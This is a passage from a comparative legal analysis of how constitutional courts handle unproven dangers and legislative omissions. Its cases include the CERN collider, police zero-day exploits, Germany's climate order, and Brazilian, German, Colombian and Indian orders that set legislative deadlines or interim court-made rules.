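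This deference has a weak point, because people who worked at CERN wrote the 2008 safety review and CERN wanted to run its machine. The Constitutional Court did not discuss whether the government needed a more independent opinion. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a later German challenge also failed on the basis of CERN's own safety reports. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge 2010) describes a US lawyer who thinks courts must be prepared to halt such experiments if necessary. The reviewers' independence probably made little difference in this case, because anyone can check the argument from cosmic rays and dense stars. It would matter much more where the main evidence of safety comes from tests that only the developer can run.

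The requirements also depend on a mature science. The judges could ask whether a warning contradicted well-established knowledge because particle physics has plenty of it. Many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI have no settled theory behind them. A claimant warning of such a danger is less likely to contradict established knowledge but also has less of it to build on. The order does not make clear how the requirements would apply in that situation.

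### Police and undisclosed software flaws

In the software case, the court reached the opposite conclusion about the danger itself. A police law in Baden-Württemberg allowed officers to infiltrate a suspect's device and intercept messages there, before encryption or after decryption. One way to do this is to use a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's developer does not know about and so cannot fix. If the police keep the flaw secret so they can use it, criminals may find it too. Four individuals and three organisations complained that the law had no rules for managing the conflict between using such flaws and getting them fixed.

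In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021), the judges readily accepted that the danger existed. Germany's information security agency already advised people to assume that any software contains flaws. The judges said the state's general responsibility for secure computers had become a specific duty because such flaws can cause major damage, users cannot protect themselves, and the authorities know about the flaw when the developer does not.

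The Court described the rules that the duty requires, which is unusually specific for a duty to protect. Each time the police consider keeping a flaw secret, they must assess the risk that others will learn of it and the benefit of using it, and they must tell the developer unless the benefit outweighs the risk. The duty also depends heavily on what the state knows. The complainants had not asked the police to go looking for flaws, and the Court did not consider dangers known only to a company.

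But the complaint was inadmissible. Complainants have to explain why the existing rules fall short, and these had not properly dealt with four sets of them:

1. a clause in the same police law requiring officers to protect their methods from unauthorised use;
2. a duty to assess the effects of risky data processing in advance;
3. a state cybersecurity act that would soon require authorities to report flaws to a new agency;
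4. a national standard for reporting security incidents.

None of these clearly solved the problem. The judges did not claim that any did, and said it was not their job to work out what each one meant.

That burden is particularly heavy for claims about fast-moving technology. The Court expected the complainants to address the second and third sets of rules, even though these entered state law only after the complainants had filed their case and the one-year time limit had expired. The complainants sent in more arguments in March 2021, but these came too late on the first point and were too thin on the cybersecurity act, which was only weeks old. A legislature that passes one partial measure after another can therefore make a complaint out of date without closing the gap.

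### The climate order

The climate complainants easily proved a danger but struggled to prove that Germany's statute was too weak, because nobody could calculate exactly how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court worked through the emissions figures in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted over time, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into an emissions budget. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, put the world's remaining budget from 2018 at 420 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 billion for 2°C. A German advisory council aimed for 1.75°C and gave Germany a share based on its population, which came to 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The statute allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030,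 which would leave barely enough for another year.

The Court decided that it could not use 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact limit, because the IPCC's margin of error for the climate's response to greenhouse gases alone was 400 billion tonnes in either direction, almost as much as the whole budget for 1.5°C. Even with a limit of 6.7 billion, the emissions the statute allowed would nearly use up Germany's budget without exceeding it. So the judges found no breach of the environmental clause. They found no breach of the duty to protect life either, partly because flood defences, cooler cities and other adaptations might keep people in Germany safe enough.

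The same uncertainty helped the complainants' other argument, about future freedom. The true budget could just as easily be smaller than the estimate, in which case people after 2030 would have to give up carbon-intensive activities very suddenly. No later parliament could undo this, because nobody yet knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Where a law may have irreversible consequences for the environment, parliament must take even mere indications of serious harm into account if they are reliable enough, so it had to prepare now for the possibility of a smaller budget.

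For someone trying to prove an uncertain danger, the most useful move in these cases is probably to argue that parliament failed to plan for a serious possibility, rather than that a law protects people too little. A wide range of estimates was enough to show the failure to plan, as long as the bad end of the range was credible, while showing that the law protected people too little required numbers that nobody had.

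The order was fairly modest and left the 2030 target in force. Parliament had until 31 December 2022 to regulate how Germany would set its targets for the years after 2030, so that people and companies would know them early enough and in enough detail to plan. The statute had left those targets to a government ordinance in 2025. The Court said parliament must either set the annual amounts itself or give the government more detailed criteria for setting them.

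The Bundestag passed an amended act on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the Court published its order and eighteen months before the deadline. It also did more than the judges had asked, raising the emissions cut required by 2030 from 55% to 65% and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The order was probably only part of the reason for the speed, because a federal election was three months away and climate change was a major campaign issue.

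### Why the climate claim succeeded

*Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* notes that hardly anyone in Germany had foreseen the outcome. This claim is the only one of the six that succeeded, so any explanation of why it did is tentative.

Scientific agreement clearly helped, and the collider complaint failed for lack of it. But it cannot fully explain the outcomes, because nobody disputed the danger of radioactivity or of software flaws, and the claimants in those cases also lost. The climate case stands out because both sides accepted the IPCC as a source. The government thought the IPCC's estimates too uncertain to support firm conclusions but did not question that they reflected the state of research. The aircraft noise case had no comparable body of agreed findings.

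A measurable threshold also helped somewhat. The judges could convert the temperature target into tonnes of emissions and compare that figure with the statute, although the result was too imprecise to prove that the statute broke the limit. There was no such figure for how many software flaws the police may keep secret.

The existing climate statute probably mattered more. It set a goal and a path towards it, and the Court held parliament to that goal, whereas the Atomic Energy Act in the nuclear case set only an open-ended standard of care. The climate statute also lightened the complainants' burden of proof. The judges explained in the software order that the climate complainants did not have to list every relevant measure, because parliament had passed a broad framework law that they could challenge instead. The software complainants had to address all the relevant provisions, which were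 scattered across several areas of law.

The last difference concerns other remedies. The Court normally wants the lower courts to hear a case first, so that it does not have to decide on uncertain facts or on laws that nobody has yet interpreted. It told the software complainants that they should have gone to the administrative courts first. It makes exceptions where a case raises only constitutional questions, where going to the lower courts would be pointless, or where people would have to break a law and risk punishment to challenge it.

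The threat of irreversible harm can also let a claimant reach Germany's Constitutional Court before the main case is decided. The collider complainant had lost in two courts, but only in proceedings for urgent relief. The Constitutional Court did not make her wait for the main case to finish, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before then, and if she was right, a later ruling would have come too late. A claimant who reaches the court early still has to give a coherent account of the danger, without the findings of fact that a full trial might have produced.

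## Setting a deadline, and what happens when it passes

Judges who find an unconstitutional omission still need the legislature to write the law, so they often set a deadline. Germany's parliament met its climate deadline eighteen months early. Most of the other legislatures described here acted late, and some passed no law at all.

### How a court picks the date

The STF first set Congress a time limit in an omission case in 2007. The case concerned a constitutional amendment of 1996, under which states may create municipalities only during a period fixed by a federal law. Congress had never passed that law, and the STF gave it 18 months to do so. According to Toffoli (2024), the court had just let several irregular state laws on municipalities stay in force for 24 months while Congress dealt with the problem, and it chose the 18-month limit with that period in mind.

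Later rulings have had no such reference point for the deadline. Cambuhy Júnior finds that the justices of the Supremo Tribunal Federal have repeatedly set 18 months but adjust the period to the case. They gave Congress 12 months in two tax cases, and 24 months in both *ADO 73* (2025), on automation, and a case about workers' participation in company management. In the management case, Justice Gilmar Mendes explained at length why the subject was difficult, but gave no reason for choosing 24 months rather than 18 or 30.

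The STF is also reluctant to call these periods deadlines. In 2007 it said it was only setting a reasonable time parameter, and it repeated this in *ADO 74* (2024), on strenuous work. In a case about tax compensation, Justice Ricardo Lewandowski described the date more practically, as the point after which the court would start to attach consequences. Legislators face no penalty for missing the date, so the pressure on them depends largely on what will happen once it passes.

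### What a court can attach to the date

Courts have attached four kinds of consequence to a deadline, counting none at all as one of them:

1. **Nothing.** The legislature remains in breach, and a claimant can only go back to court.
2. **An existing law expires.** This works only for relative omissions, where there is a law to lose.
3. **Another public body makes the rule**, usually one with technical knowledge of the subject.
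4. **The court makes the rule itself.** It can also do so on the first day, without waiting for the deadline.

A law's expiry date puts pressure on a legislature only if the legislature wants to keep the law. In 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected that the wealth tax favoured land over other assets, and allowed the tax to continue only until the end of 1996. Parliament passed no replacement, and Germany has not levied the tax since.

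A Brazilian case from 2010 turned out differently because state governments needed the money from a federal revenue fund. The STF found that the law dividing the fund did too little to reduce inequality between regions, but kept the law in force until the end of 2012. Congress replaced it in July 2013, more than six months late.

Some Brazilian scholars would go further and stop Congress from voting on other business until it has dealt with the missing law. Arthur Maximus Monteiro objects that this could paralyse Congress, since nobody has explained what would happen if it still refused. Cambuhy Júnior replies that the constitution already blocks other votes when Congress delays the president's urgent bills, though he says the STF should not impose such a measure without new legislation authorising it. His reply is convincing where Congress has merely neglected a subject, but a Congress deeply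 divided over it might stay blocked for a long time.

A 2023 bill in Congress, prepared by a commission of jurists under Mendes, would add deadlines and fallback rules made by the court to the statute on omission cases. A 2020 bill would instead bar omission cases on any subject that had been before Congress in the previous five years, which would end most of them because someone has usually introduced a bill.

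### Brazil: municipalities

Congress first responded to the 2007 ruling in December 2008, about fifteen months after the STF published it, by amending the constitution to validate municipalities that states had created by the end of 2006. This solved the most urgent practical problem, the doubtful legal status of existing towns. But Congress did not pass the law on future municipalities within the 18 months.

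Congress then passed that law twice, in 2013 and 2014, but President Dilma Rousseff vetoed both bills in full. The finance ministry had warned that new municipalities would add spending without adding revenue and would take money from existing ones that shared the same federal fund. Congress let both vetoes stand. Another bill, introduced in 2015, received urgent status in May 2018, and the Chamber of Deputies debated it that June without voting. Members asked eight times between November 2019 and April 2024 to put it back on the agenda.

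The governor of Pará, a state in the Amazon, eventually asked the STF to find Congress in breach again. In a vote prepared for a session in November 2024, more than 17 years after the first ruling, Toffoli proposed rejecting the claim. He acknowledged that the STF had found a breach in 2007 even though a president had vetoed an earlier bill in 2003. But he argued that this case was different because Congress had dropped the subject after the 2003 veto but had kept working on it after the later ones.

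This is hard to reconcile with the court's position that pending bills do not excuse a failure to decide, since the Chamber had not voted on the 2015 bill in the six years after debating it. Toffoli did identify a weakness in the remedy, however, because the STF had addressed its order to Congress, and a law also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Brazil: tax compensation for the states

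Brazil exempted exports from a state tax on goods. A 2003 constitutional amendment promised the states compensation under a law that Congress then failed to pass. Pará sued in 2013, and fifteen other states and the Federal District joined in support. On 30 November 2016 the STF gave Congress 12 months to pass the law. If Congress missed the deadline, the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending, would set the annual total and each state's share until a law existed.

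Welsch and Silva describe what happened next in *Técnicas estruturais em controle concentrado*. The deadline passed without a law, and the federal government asked for more time. Mendes granted 12 months from February 2019 and later another 90 days. Some states had offered to negotiate, so he called a conciliation hearing, which the STF had never done in this type of constitutional case. The federal and state governments reached a settlement in May 2020, and the STF approved it on 20 May. Congress passed a law with substantially the same content on 29 December 2020, 49 months after the ruling.

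The prospect of auditors setting the payments probably encouraged a settlement, because neither side could be sure what figure the auditors would choose. But the STF may also postpone a fallback rather than use it, as it did here. Although Congress was in breach, the federal and state governments negotiated the content of the law.

### Brazil: paternity leave

The STF took more than three years to agree on a remedy for the missing law on paternity leave. In November 2020 Justice Edson Fachin proposed giving Congress 18 months to pass one and, according to Toffoli (2020), applying the maternity leave rules to fathers as far as possible until a law existed. The final ruling of 14 December 2023, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 20* (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2023), was more cautious. It kept the 18 months but left fathers with the temporary five days in the meantime. If Congress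 missed the deadline, the STF would set the length of leave itself.

The period ran out in July 2025, according to the local news site Itabira Online. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 15.371, de 31 de março de 2026* (2026) about 27 months after the ruling and more than eight months after the deadline. The law creates a social security benefit for fathers on leave. Agência Senado's *Sancionado o aumento gradual da licença-paternidade* (2026) reports that leave will also rise in stages to 20 days, and that it had remained limited to five days until then. The STF had evidently not used the power it had reserved for itself.

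The law began as a 2007 Senate bill, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5811, de 2025* (2026). The bill had been pending for about sixteen years when the STF ruled, and it became law less than two and a half years later. The timing suggests the ruling helped, but many members of Congress must already have supported longer leave.

### Brazil: company management and the wealth tax

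In February 2025 the STF unanimously held that Congress had failed to regulate workers' participation in company management. The constitution grants this right "exceptionally" and leaves the details to legislation. Existing rules covered state-owned companies and companies that issue shares, but not the many other types of business. Both houses of Congress denied that they were late, but the Attorney General, who represents the federal government, sided with the claimant.

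The Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 85* (2025) gives Congress 24 months to legislate but sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The period cannot end before February 2027. Mendes's comparison of foreign laws may help explain why there is no fallback. A German law of 1951 gives workers equal representation on some supervisory boards, while France relies more on bodies similar to unions. Judges could fairly easily set a number of days for paternity leave, but a fallback here would require them to choose a whole system of company governance.

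The wealth-tax case produced an even weaker order, with no deadline. Brazil's constitution lets the federal government tax large fortunes under a law that Congress has never passed. Wikiwand's *ADO 55* records that the Socialism and Liberty Party sued in October 2019 and that the STF decided the case on 6 November 2025, with Justice Luiz Fux dissenting. TRF6's *Informativo N. 053/2025* (2025), a bulletin of one of Brazil's federal regional courts, reports that the justices held that Congress was in default.

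By Cambuhy Júnior's count, which runs to November 2024, the STF had not issued a ruling since 2005 that merely declared the legislature's failure to act. A stronger remedy is difficult when the missing law is a tax, because somebody has to decide who pays, on which assets and at what rate, and democracies normally reserve those choices for elected legislators. A threat by the court to create the tax itself would therefore not be very credible.

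### Germany: inheritance tax and triage

On 17 December 2014, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany's inheritance tax gave excessive privileges to people who inherited businesses. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2016, about 18 months, to change the rules. The Bundestag passed a bill six days before the deadline, but in July the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, refused to accept it.

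The Court then announced that it would take up the case again at the end of September. The two chambers reached a compromise about a week before then, and the Bundesrat approved the final bill on 14 October, three and a half months after the deadline. Parliament backdated the new rules to 1 July, so formally there was no gap. The old rules had stayed in force in the meantime, and businesses lost nothing by the delay. The announcement of a second hearing probably put more pressure on the politicians than the original deadline had.

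The triage case was about who should get intensive care if a pandemic left hospitals without enough beds. People with disabilities feared that doctors would rank them last. On 16 December 2021 the Court held that parliament had violated its duty to protect them from discrimination. It told parliament to act without delay but set no date. The Bundestag passed a law within 11 months, in November 2022. The law required doctors to decide by each patient's current, short-term chance of survival and barred them from withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

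Emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the law because it restricted how they practised their profession. On 23 September 2025 the Court declared it void, ruling that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Federal power over infectious diseases covers measures to contain them, but these rules dealt with the allocation of treatment, which is a matter for the states. In 2021 the judges had referred only to "the legislature", without specifying federal or state. Although parliament had acted quickly, the 2025 decision left people with disabilities without the federal protection they had won almost four years earlier.

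### Colombia and India: requests without a deadline

Colombia's Constitutional Court has often asked Congress to legislate without setting any consequence for failing to do so. In 2009 it decided a dispute over twins whose father had arranged for another woman to bear them. The Court noted that Colombian law had no specific rules on surrogacy and discussed the safeguards such rules might contain. It has since urged the authorities to regulate surrogacy, and in 2022 it asked the government to send Congress a bill within six months. Legislators introduced many bills, but fifteen years after the 2009 ruling Colombia still had no surrogacy law.

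The Court may have made this delay easier for Congress. Parents, children and surrogates can bring a tutela over custody, registration or parental leave, and judges then settle the dispute. That helps the people involved but reduces the pressure on Congress to pass a general law.

India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy on 24 August 2017. It did not order legislation, but it noted that the government had appointed an expert committee on data protection and recommended that the government put a robust system in place. The committee produced a draft in 2018. The government introduced a bill in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 and started again with a shorter one. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, almost six years after the judgment. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, more than eight years after the judgment,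 and gave companies another 18 months to comply with the main duties.

The judgment's influence is hard to isolate. The government was already working on a law, having appointed the committee about three weeks before the Court ruled. But it appointed the committee while the privacy case was under way and its lawyers were arguing that the constitution contained no general right to privacy. The litigation may therefore have influenced the government before the judgment.

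### How to judge whether an order worked

Whether a law exists is the easiest thing to check, but it is a poor measure of success. Judging success means asking at least four questions.

Whether a law was on time is best judged against the original deadline, with extensions reported separately. Otherwise, a court can make a late law count as on time by extending the deadline.

A legislature can pass a law and still fail to comply with the order if the law lacks the required content. Brazil's amendment on municipalities dealt with the past but left out the rules for the future, which Cambuhy Júnior rightly counts as non-compliance. Compliance is harder to judge when the court asked for a law without saying much about what it should contain.

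Laws passed in response to court orders have not always lasted. The German triage law was void within three years of taking effect. The STF later found that the Brazilian law on the revenue fund violated equality as well, and allowed it to stay in force only until the end of 2025.

The hardest question is whether the legislature would have passed the law without the ruling, because nobody can observe that. Some useful clues are how long the subject had been stalled in the legislature, whether drafting had begun before the case, and whether legislators changed course shortly after the ruling.

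| Case | On time? | Required content? | Has it lasted? | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities, Brazil | No law on future municipalities by November 2024 | Only for existing municipalities | The validation is permanent | The states' irregular laws already created pressure to validate |
| Tax compensation, Brazil | No, about three years after the original date | Yes, through a settlement | Congress repealed the constitutional clause in 2021, after the settlement | Unlikely so soon, after 13 years without a law |
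| Paternity leave, Brazil | No, more than eight months late | Yes | Too early to tell | Possibly, but the bill had waited 16 years |
| Inheritance tax, Germany | No, three and a half months late | Parliament narrowed the privileges, though critics think too little | Yes, for its first nine years | Unlikely in 2016 |
| Triage, Germany | No date; within 11 months | Probably | No | Unlikely, since parliament had left the matter to doctors |
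| Data protection, India | No date; almost six years | Partly; critics object to the exemptions for government agencies | Too early to tell | Quite likely, but perhaps later |

The answers in the last column are judgements, and other people could reasonably fill it in differently.

### What the Brazilian counts show

Successful omission actions are rare. Barros examined all 76 actions filed between 27 October 2009, when the statute on the procedure took effect, and 7 August 2024. The STF gave final decisions on the merits in eight of these cases in 2022 and eleven in 2023, the two highest annual totals. It upheld the claim at least partly in only five of those nineteen.

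Cambuhy Júnior measured what Congress did afterwards, which Barros did not. He checked whether the required rules followed the fifteen rulings in favour of claimants up to November 2024, including some from before 2009. He counted a ruling as obeyed if the authorities passed the law or achieved the same result in another way, such as a settlement. Congress or the responsible authorities had obeyed five rulings and had not obeyed four. The deadline had not yet passed for another five, and he could not find enough information about the remaining one.

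| What the STF ordered | Rulings | Complied | Did not comply | Unknown or still running in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline with no consequence | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deadline, after which another body or the STF makes the rule | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Court-made rule from the start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing law expires | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subjects of the cases may explain why notice alone did better than a bare deadline. Cambuhy Júnior points out that both successes with notice concerned the pay or conditions of public employees, who are well placed to lobby for a law. The two failed deadlines concerned new municipalities and a tax on gifts and inheritances from abroad. In the tax case, Congress put a provisional rule into a constitutional amendment but missed the 12-month deadline for passing the law the STF had asked for.

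The overall success rate of five out of nine also looks weaker under the four questions above. Two of the five successes were the tax settlement, which came years after the original deadline, and the revenue-fund law, which was passed late and proved unconstitutional. The clearest success among the rulings with a deadline concerned a car tax exemption for people with disabilities that had left out deaf people. In 2020 the STF extended the exemption to them immediately and gave Congress 18 months to legislate. Congress wrote the extension into law in 2021, within the deadline. But this was an easy case, since Congress mainly had to copy a rule already in force.

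The 2026 law on paternity leave makes the pattern somewhat clearer. All three deadlines with a delayed consequence and a known outcome led to a law, though each law came after the original date. Neither of the two deadlines without a consequence that had expired by November 2024 had produced the required law. This supports Cambuhy Júnior's conclusion that a deadline needs a sanction, but five cases are too few to establish it. The STF may also attach fallbacks mainly where a workable one is available, such as a payment formula or a number of days of leave, and Congress may find those subjects easier to agree on anyway.

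## Applying court-made rules until the legislature acts

A claimant who wins only a deadline for the legislature may gain nothing if the legislature misses it. People can use a court-made interim rule even if the legislature never responds. Judges usually take such a rule from the constitution or from a statute written for a similar case, and sometimes they write their own.

Brazil's drafters considered a milder alternative. Rodrigues and Barros recount in *A ação direta de inconstitucionalidade por omissão e a evolução da jurisprudência* that Michel Temer, then a deputy and later president, proposed that the STF send Congress a bill if Congress missed the court's deadline. A subcommittee adopted the idea in 1987, but later drafts dropped it. Congress would have kept the final vote, though it could have ignored the court's bill as easily as any other.

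### Applying the constitution directly

Judges can apply a constitutional clause directly if it is specific enough to decide a case. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contained two such clauses on family law. One made men and women equal, and laws that conflicted with it were to lapse after 31 March 1953. Parliament missed that date, so family judges had to work out the rights of husbands and wives case by case. Parliament passed an Equal Rights Act in June 1957, more than four years late. The act still gave fathers the final say when parents disagreed about a child, and the Constitutional Court struck down that provision in 1959.

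The other clause required parliament to give children born outside marriage the same opportunities as other children, but set no deadline. The Constitutional Court set one in January 1969, in a dispute over child support. The complainant was born outside marriage in 1950, and her father had agreed to pay her a monthly sum. After he died in 1962, she received an orphan's pension larger than the support, and his main heir refused to pay. A court in Kiel sided with the heir. According to *Establishment of kinship (maternity / paternity)*, a digest published by Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), the judges recognized that this treated her worse than a child born within marriage, but regarded the clause as only an instruction to parliament.

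The Constitutional Court held that parliament's time had not quite run out, because it had been extremely busy and the reform needed thorough preparation. But it would run out when the parliamentary term ended that autumn, and from then on the courts would have to apply the clause themselves as far as possible. The complainant did not have to wait for that date, because the Kiel judges should already have taken the clause into account when interpreting the existing law on child support.

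Parliament passed the reform in August 1969, less than seven months after the ruling and before the term ended. It took effect on 1 July 1970, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in a later case. The ruling can't have had much influence on the content, because the government had sent parliament the bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die rechtliche Stellung der unehelichen Kinder*, 1967) more than a year before it. But German bills lapse at the end of a term, and the ruling probably made it harder for parliament to let this one lapse. Legislators also had good reason not to leave the reform to the courts, because a judge can easily refuse to set a pension off against child support but would find it much harder to create a new law of inheritance case by case.

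### Borrowing a statute

Brazil's justices took almost twenty years to start filling gaps in the law for everyone affected by applying statutes written for other situations. In 1989 they held that the writ of injunction, like the direct action for omission, allowed them to do little more than formally notify Congress. Carneiro Neto (2022), in *Análise da extensão de sentido e das possibilidades criadas pelo parágrafo primeiro*, notes that people often considered such rulings useless.

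The STF began to loosen this approach in 1991. In one case it gave Congress 60 days to legislate on compensation for people whom the military regime had barred from working in civil aviation. If Congress missed the deadline, the claimant could sue for damages. In another case it gave Congress six months, after which a charity would receive the tax exemption it had asked for if Congress had still not legislated. These rulings helped only the claimants.

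The larger change came in cases about strikes by public employees. The constitution lets them strike within limits set by law, but Congress had never set the limits. In 1994 the STF had only declared that Congress had failed to act. On 25 October 2007, in cases brought by three unions, it ruled that public employees could strike under the 1989 statute for private companies until Congress passed a law for them. Three justices would have limited the ruling to the workers the unions represented, but the majority applied it to all civilian public employees.

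An advantage of borrowing a statute is that legislators have already debated and passed it, but they had a different situation in mind. A factory strike costs the owner money, while a public hospital strike mainly hurts patients. The justices therefore allowed courts to apply the statute's stricter rules on essential services to other public services too.

The STF filled further gaps as they appeared. In 2016 it decided that public employers must normally deduct strike days from pay. In 2017 it barred police officers from striking, although one of the three unions in the 2007 cases had represented police officers. Carneiro Neto found that by 2022, 15 years after the STF had supplied a rule, Congress had still not passed a law. By then the STF's decisions formed a small body of strike law that no legislature had voted on as a whole.

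### Borrowing a criminal law

The STF used the same technique to extend a criminal statute. Brazil's constitution requires the law to punish discrimination that violates fundamental rights. A 1989 statute makes racism a crime, but Congress had passed no such law on discrimination against gay and transgender people when the Popular Socialist Party filed a direct action for omission, ADO 26, in December 2013. In June 2019 the STF held by eight votes to three that the racism statute covers homophobic and transphobic conduct until Congress passes a specific law. The ruling protects religious teaching that does not amount to hate speech.

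One objection is that the constitution also says there is no crime without a prior law. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski agreed that Congress was in breach but thought that only Congress could create a crime. Justice Celso de Mello, who wrote the leading vote, answered that the STF was interpreting an existing crime. In 2003 the court had upheld the conviction of a publisher of antisemitic books on the ground that racism means treating a group of people as inferior and has no basis in biology. Mello thought the same reasoning applied to sexual orientation and gender identity.

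This answer fits poorly with the rest of the ruling. If the racism statute already covered homophobia, Congress had left much less of a gap than the STF said. If it didn't, the ruling made new conduct criminal. The STF applied its reading only to later acts, which is fairer to defendants but suggests that the ruling was closer to creating a crime than to interpreting an existing one. Borrowing the strike law did not raise this problem, because it mainly let people use a right they already had.

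### Writing guidelines

India's Supreme Court had no existing statute to apply to sexual harassment at work. Bhanwari Devi, a social worker in Rajasthan, was gang-raped in 1992 after trying to stop a child marriage. Women's groups then asked the court to protect working women generally. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan*, decided in August 1997, the judges wrote guidelines and made them binding on public and private employers until Parliament passed a law.

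The guidelines defined sexual harassment and required employers to set up complaints committees. A woman had to chair each committee, at least half its members had to be women, and one member had to come from outside the organisation. The judges drew much of this from the UN convention on discrimination against women, which India had ratified in 1993. The government consented to the guidelines through its Solicitor General, which makes *Vishaka* a weaker precedent for imposing rules on an unwilling government.

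In October 2012 the court found that many states and employers had still not followed the guidelines properly, and it issued further directions. Parliament passed its own law in February 2013, and the president approved it that April, 15 years and eight months after the judgment. The law largely kept the committees but extended protection to domestic workers and introduced fines for employers who failed to set up a committee. The bill had been before Parliament since 2010, and the final vote came ten weeks after a gang rape in Delhi that caused mass protests. The protests may have influenced the timing more than the guidelines did.

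Judges can also write much more detailed interim rules. When Germany's Constitutional Court rejected parts of the abortion law in 1993, it set out its own rules on counselling, including who could provide it. Those rules applied until parliament amended the law in August 1995.

### A vague rule in Colombia

Colombia's Constitutional Court tried to leave more of the decision to Congress. The civil code defined marriage as a contract between a man and a woman. In *C-577*, decided in July 2011, the court upheld that definition but found that same-sex couples lacked adequate legal means to form a family. It gave Congress until 20 June 2013, almost 23 months, to pass a law. After that date, couples could go to a judge or notary to "formalise and solemnise" their contractual bond.

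Colombia's Senate rejected a same-sex marriage bill by 51 votes to 17 in April 2013, and the court's fallback rule took effect two months later. The rule's meaning was unclear because the court had not said whether the bond it allowed was a marriage. Some judges married same-sex couples, while others refused. Notaries offered a special contract that they did not call marriage. The Inspector General, a strong opponent of same-sex marriage, challenged several of the weddings.

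The Constitutional Court ruled in April 2016 that same-sex couples could marry and that the contracts signed since June 2013 counted as marriages. The court had probably chosen the vague wording out of respect for Congress, but the wording left couples in doubt for almost three years, and the judges had to decide the question anyway.

### Brazil's rules for online platforms

Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law protected platforms from liability for users' posts unless they ignored a specific court order (Massaro and Reis, *From Shield to Scrutiny*, 2025). The law already made exceptions, including one for intimate images published without consent. The Senate tried to go further in 2020 by passing a bill on online disinformation, but the Chamber of Deputies withdrew it from a planned vote in May 2023.

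The STF decided the matter in two ordinary lawsuits, so nobody had to file an omission action. In one, a teacher had won the removal of an online group and compensation. The platform appealed on the ground that it had removed the group after a court ordered it to. The STF's summary sheet, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, records that the justices ruled on 26 June 2025 by eight votes to three. They held that article 19 gave fundamental rights and democracy too little protection, which amounted to a partial omission. They kept the article's text but said how judges must read it until there is new legislation. *O Supremo Legislador?* (Cruz, 2025) examines this technique, which Brazilian lawyers call interpretation in conformity with the constitution.

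In June 2026 the STF adjusted the rules after the parties had asked for clarification. Toffoli set out the revised text in *Proposta consolidada*:

| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Insults, defamation and similar offences | After ignoring a court order, as before |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | After failing to act on a complaint, unless careful review leaves reasonable doubt that the content is unlawful |
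| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution | Without any complaint, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| A closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and incitement to suicide | When it systematically fails to take adequate measures against such content |
| Email, private messages and closed video meetings | After ignoring a court order, as before |
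| Online marketplaces | Under the consumer protection code |

The court borrowed much of this interim rule from existing law. The rule on complaints comes from the internet law's own provision on intimate images, and the rule on marketplaces comes from consumer law. The list of grave crimes includes homophobic and transphobic content through the racism statute, so this interim rule rests partly on the 2019 rule.

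Other parts are new regulation. Platforms must publish annual transparency reports, offer complaint channels to everyone, including people who don't use the platform, and keep a legal representative in Brazil. Justices André Mendonça and Nunes Marques dissented in part from several of these duties. The objection to detailed court-made rules is strongest here, because there are many reasonable ways to design a transparency report and the constitution doesn't require any particular one. But a right to complain is of little use if the platform has no channel for receiving complaints.

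The STF set an open-ended standard for the technical measures. For the grave crimes, a platform's measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety that the state of the art allows for that kind of service. Platforms had 60 days after the court published the minutes of the June ruling to put such measures in place. The standard can rise as moderation tools improve, without a new ruling. But platforms will often learn what it required only after someone has sued them.

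### What Congress has done about platforms

The STF ends its ruling by appealing to Congress to pass a law that fixes the shortcomings, but it sets no deadline. It also says that the government may regulate the subject in the meantime. The president issued decrees on 20 May 2026, before the STF had settled the final wording. The main one, the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), changed the regulations under the internet law and took effect on 20 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. A senior government official, quoted by Coutinho (2026) in *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil*, said that the decrees create no new obligations and only adapt the existing regulations to the ruling.

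Many legislators disagree. One deputy argued in a speech published by the Câmara dos Deputados that any new internet rules should come through bills debated in the Chamber. Four senators proposed measures to suspend the decree. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 467, de 2026* (2026), the Senate combined them and sent them to its constitutional committee on 28 May. Senator Esperidião Amin, who proposed one of them, complained on 12 August that none yet had a rapporteur, the member who prepares a bill for a vote. The session record, the Senado Federal's *113ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2026), shows that leaders representing 32 senators supported him in seeking an urgent vote. A request needed the support of only 21. Even if the Senate and the Chamber agreed to suspend the decree, the court's rules would still apply.

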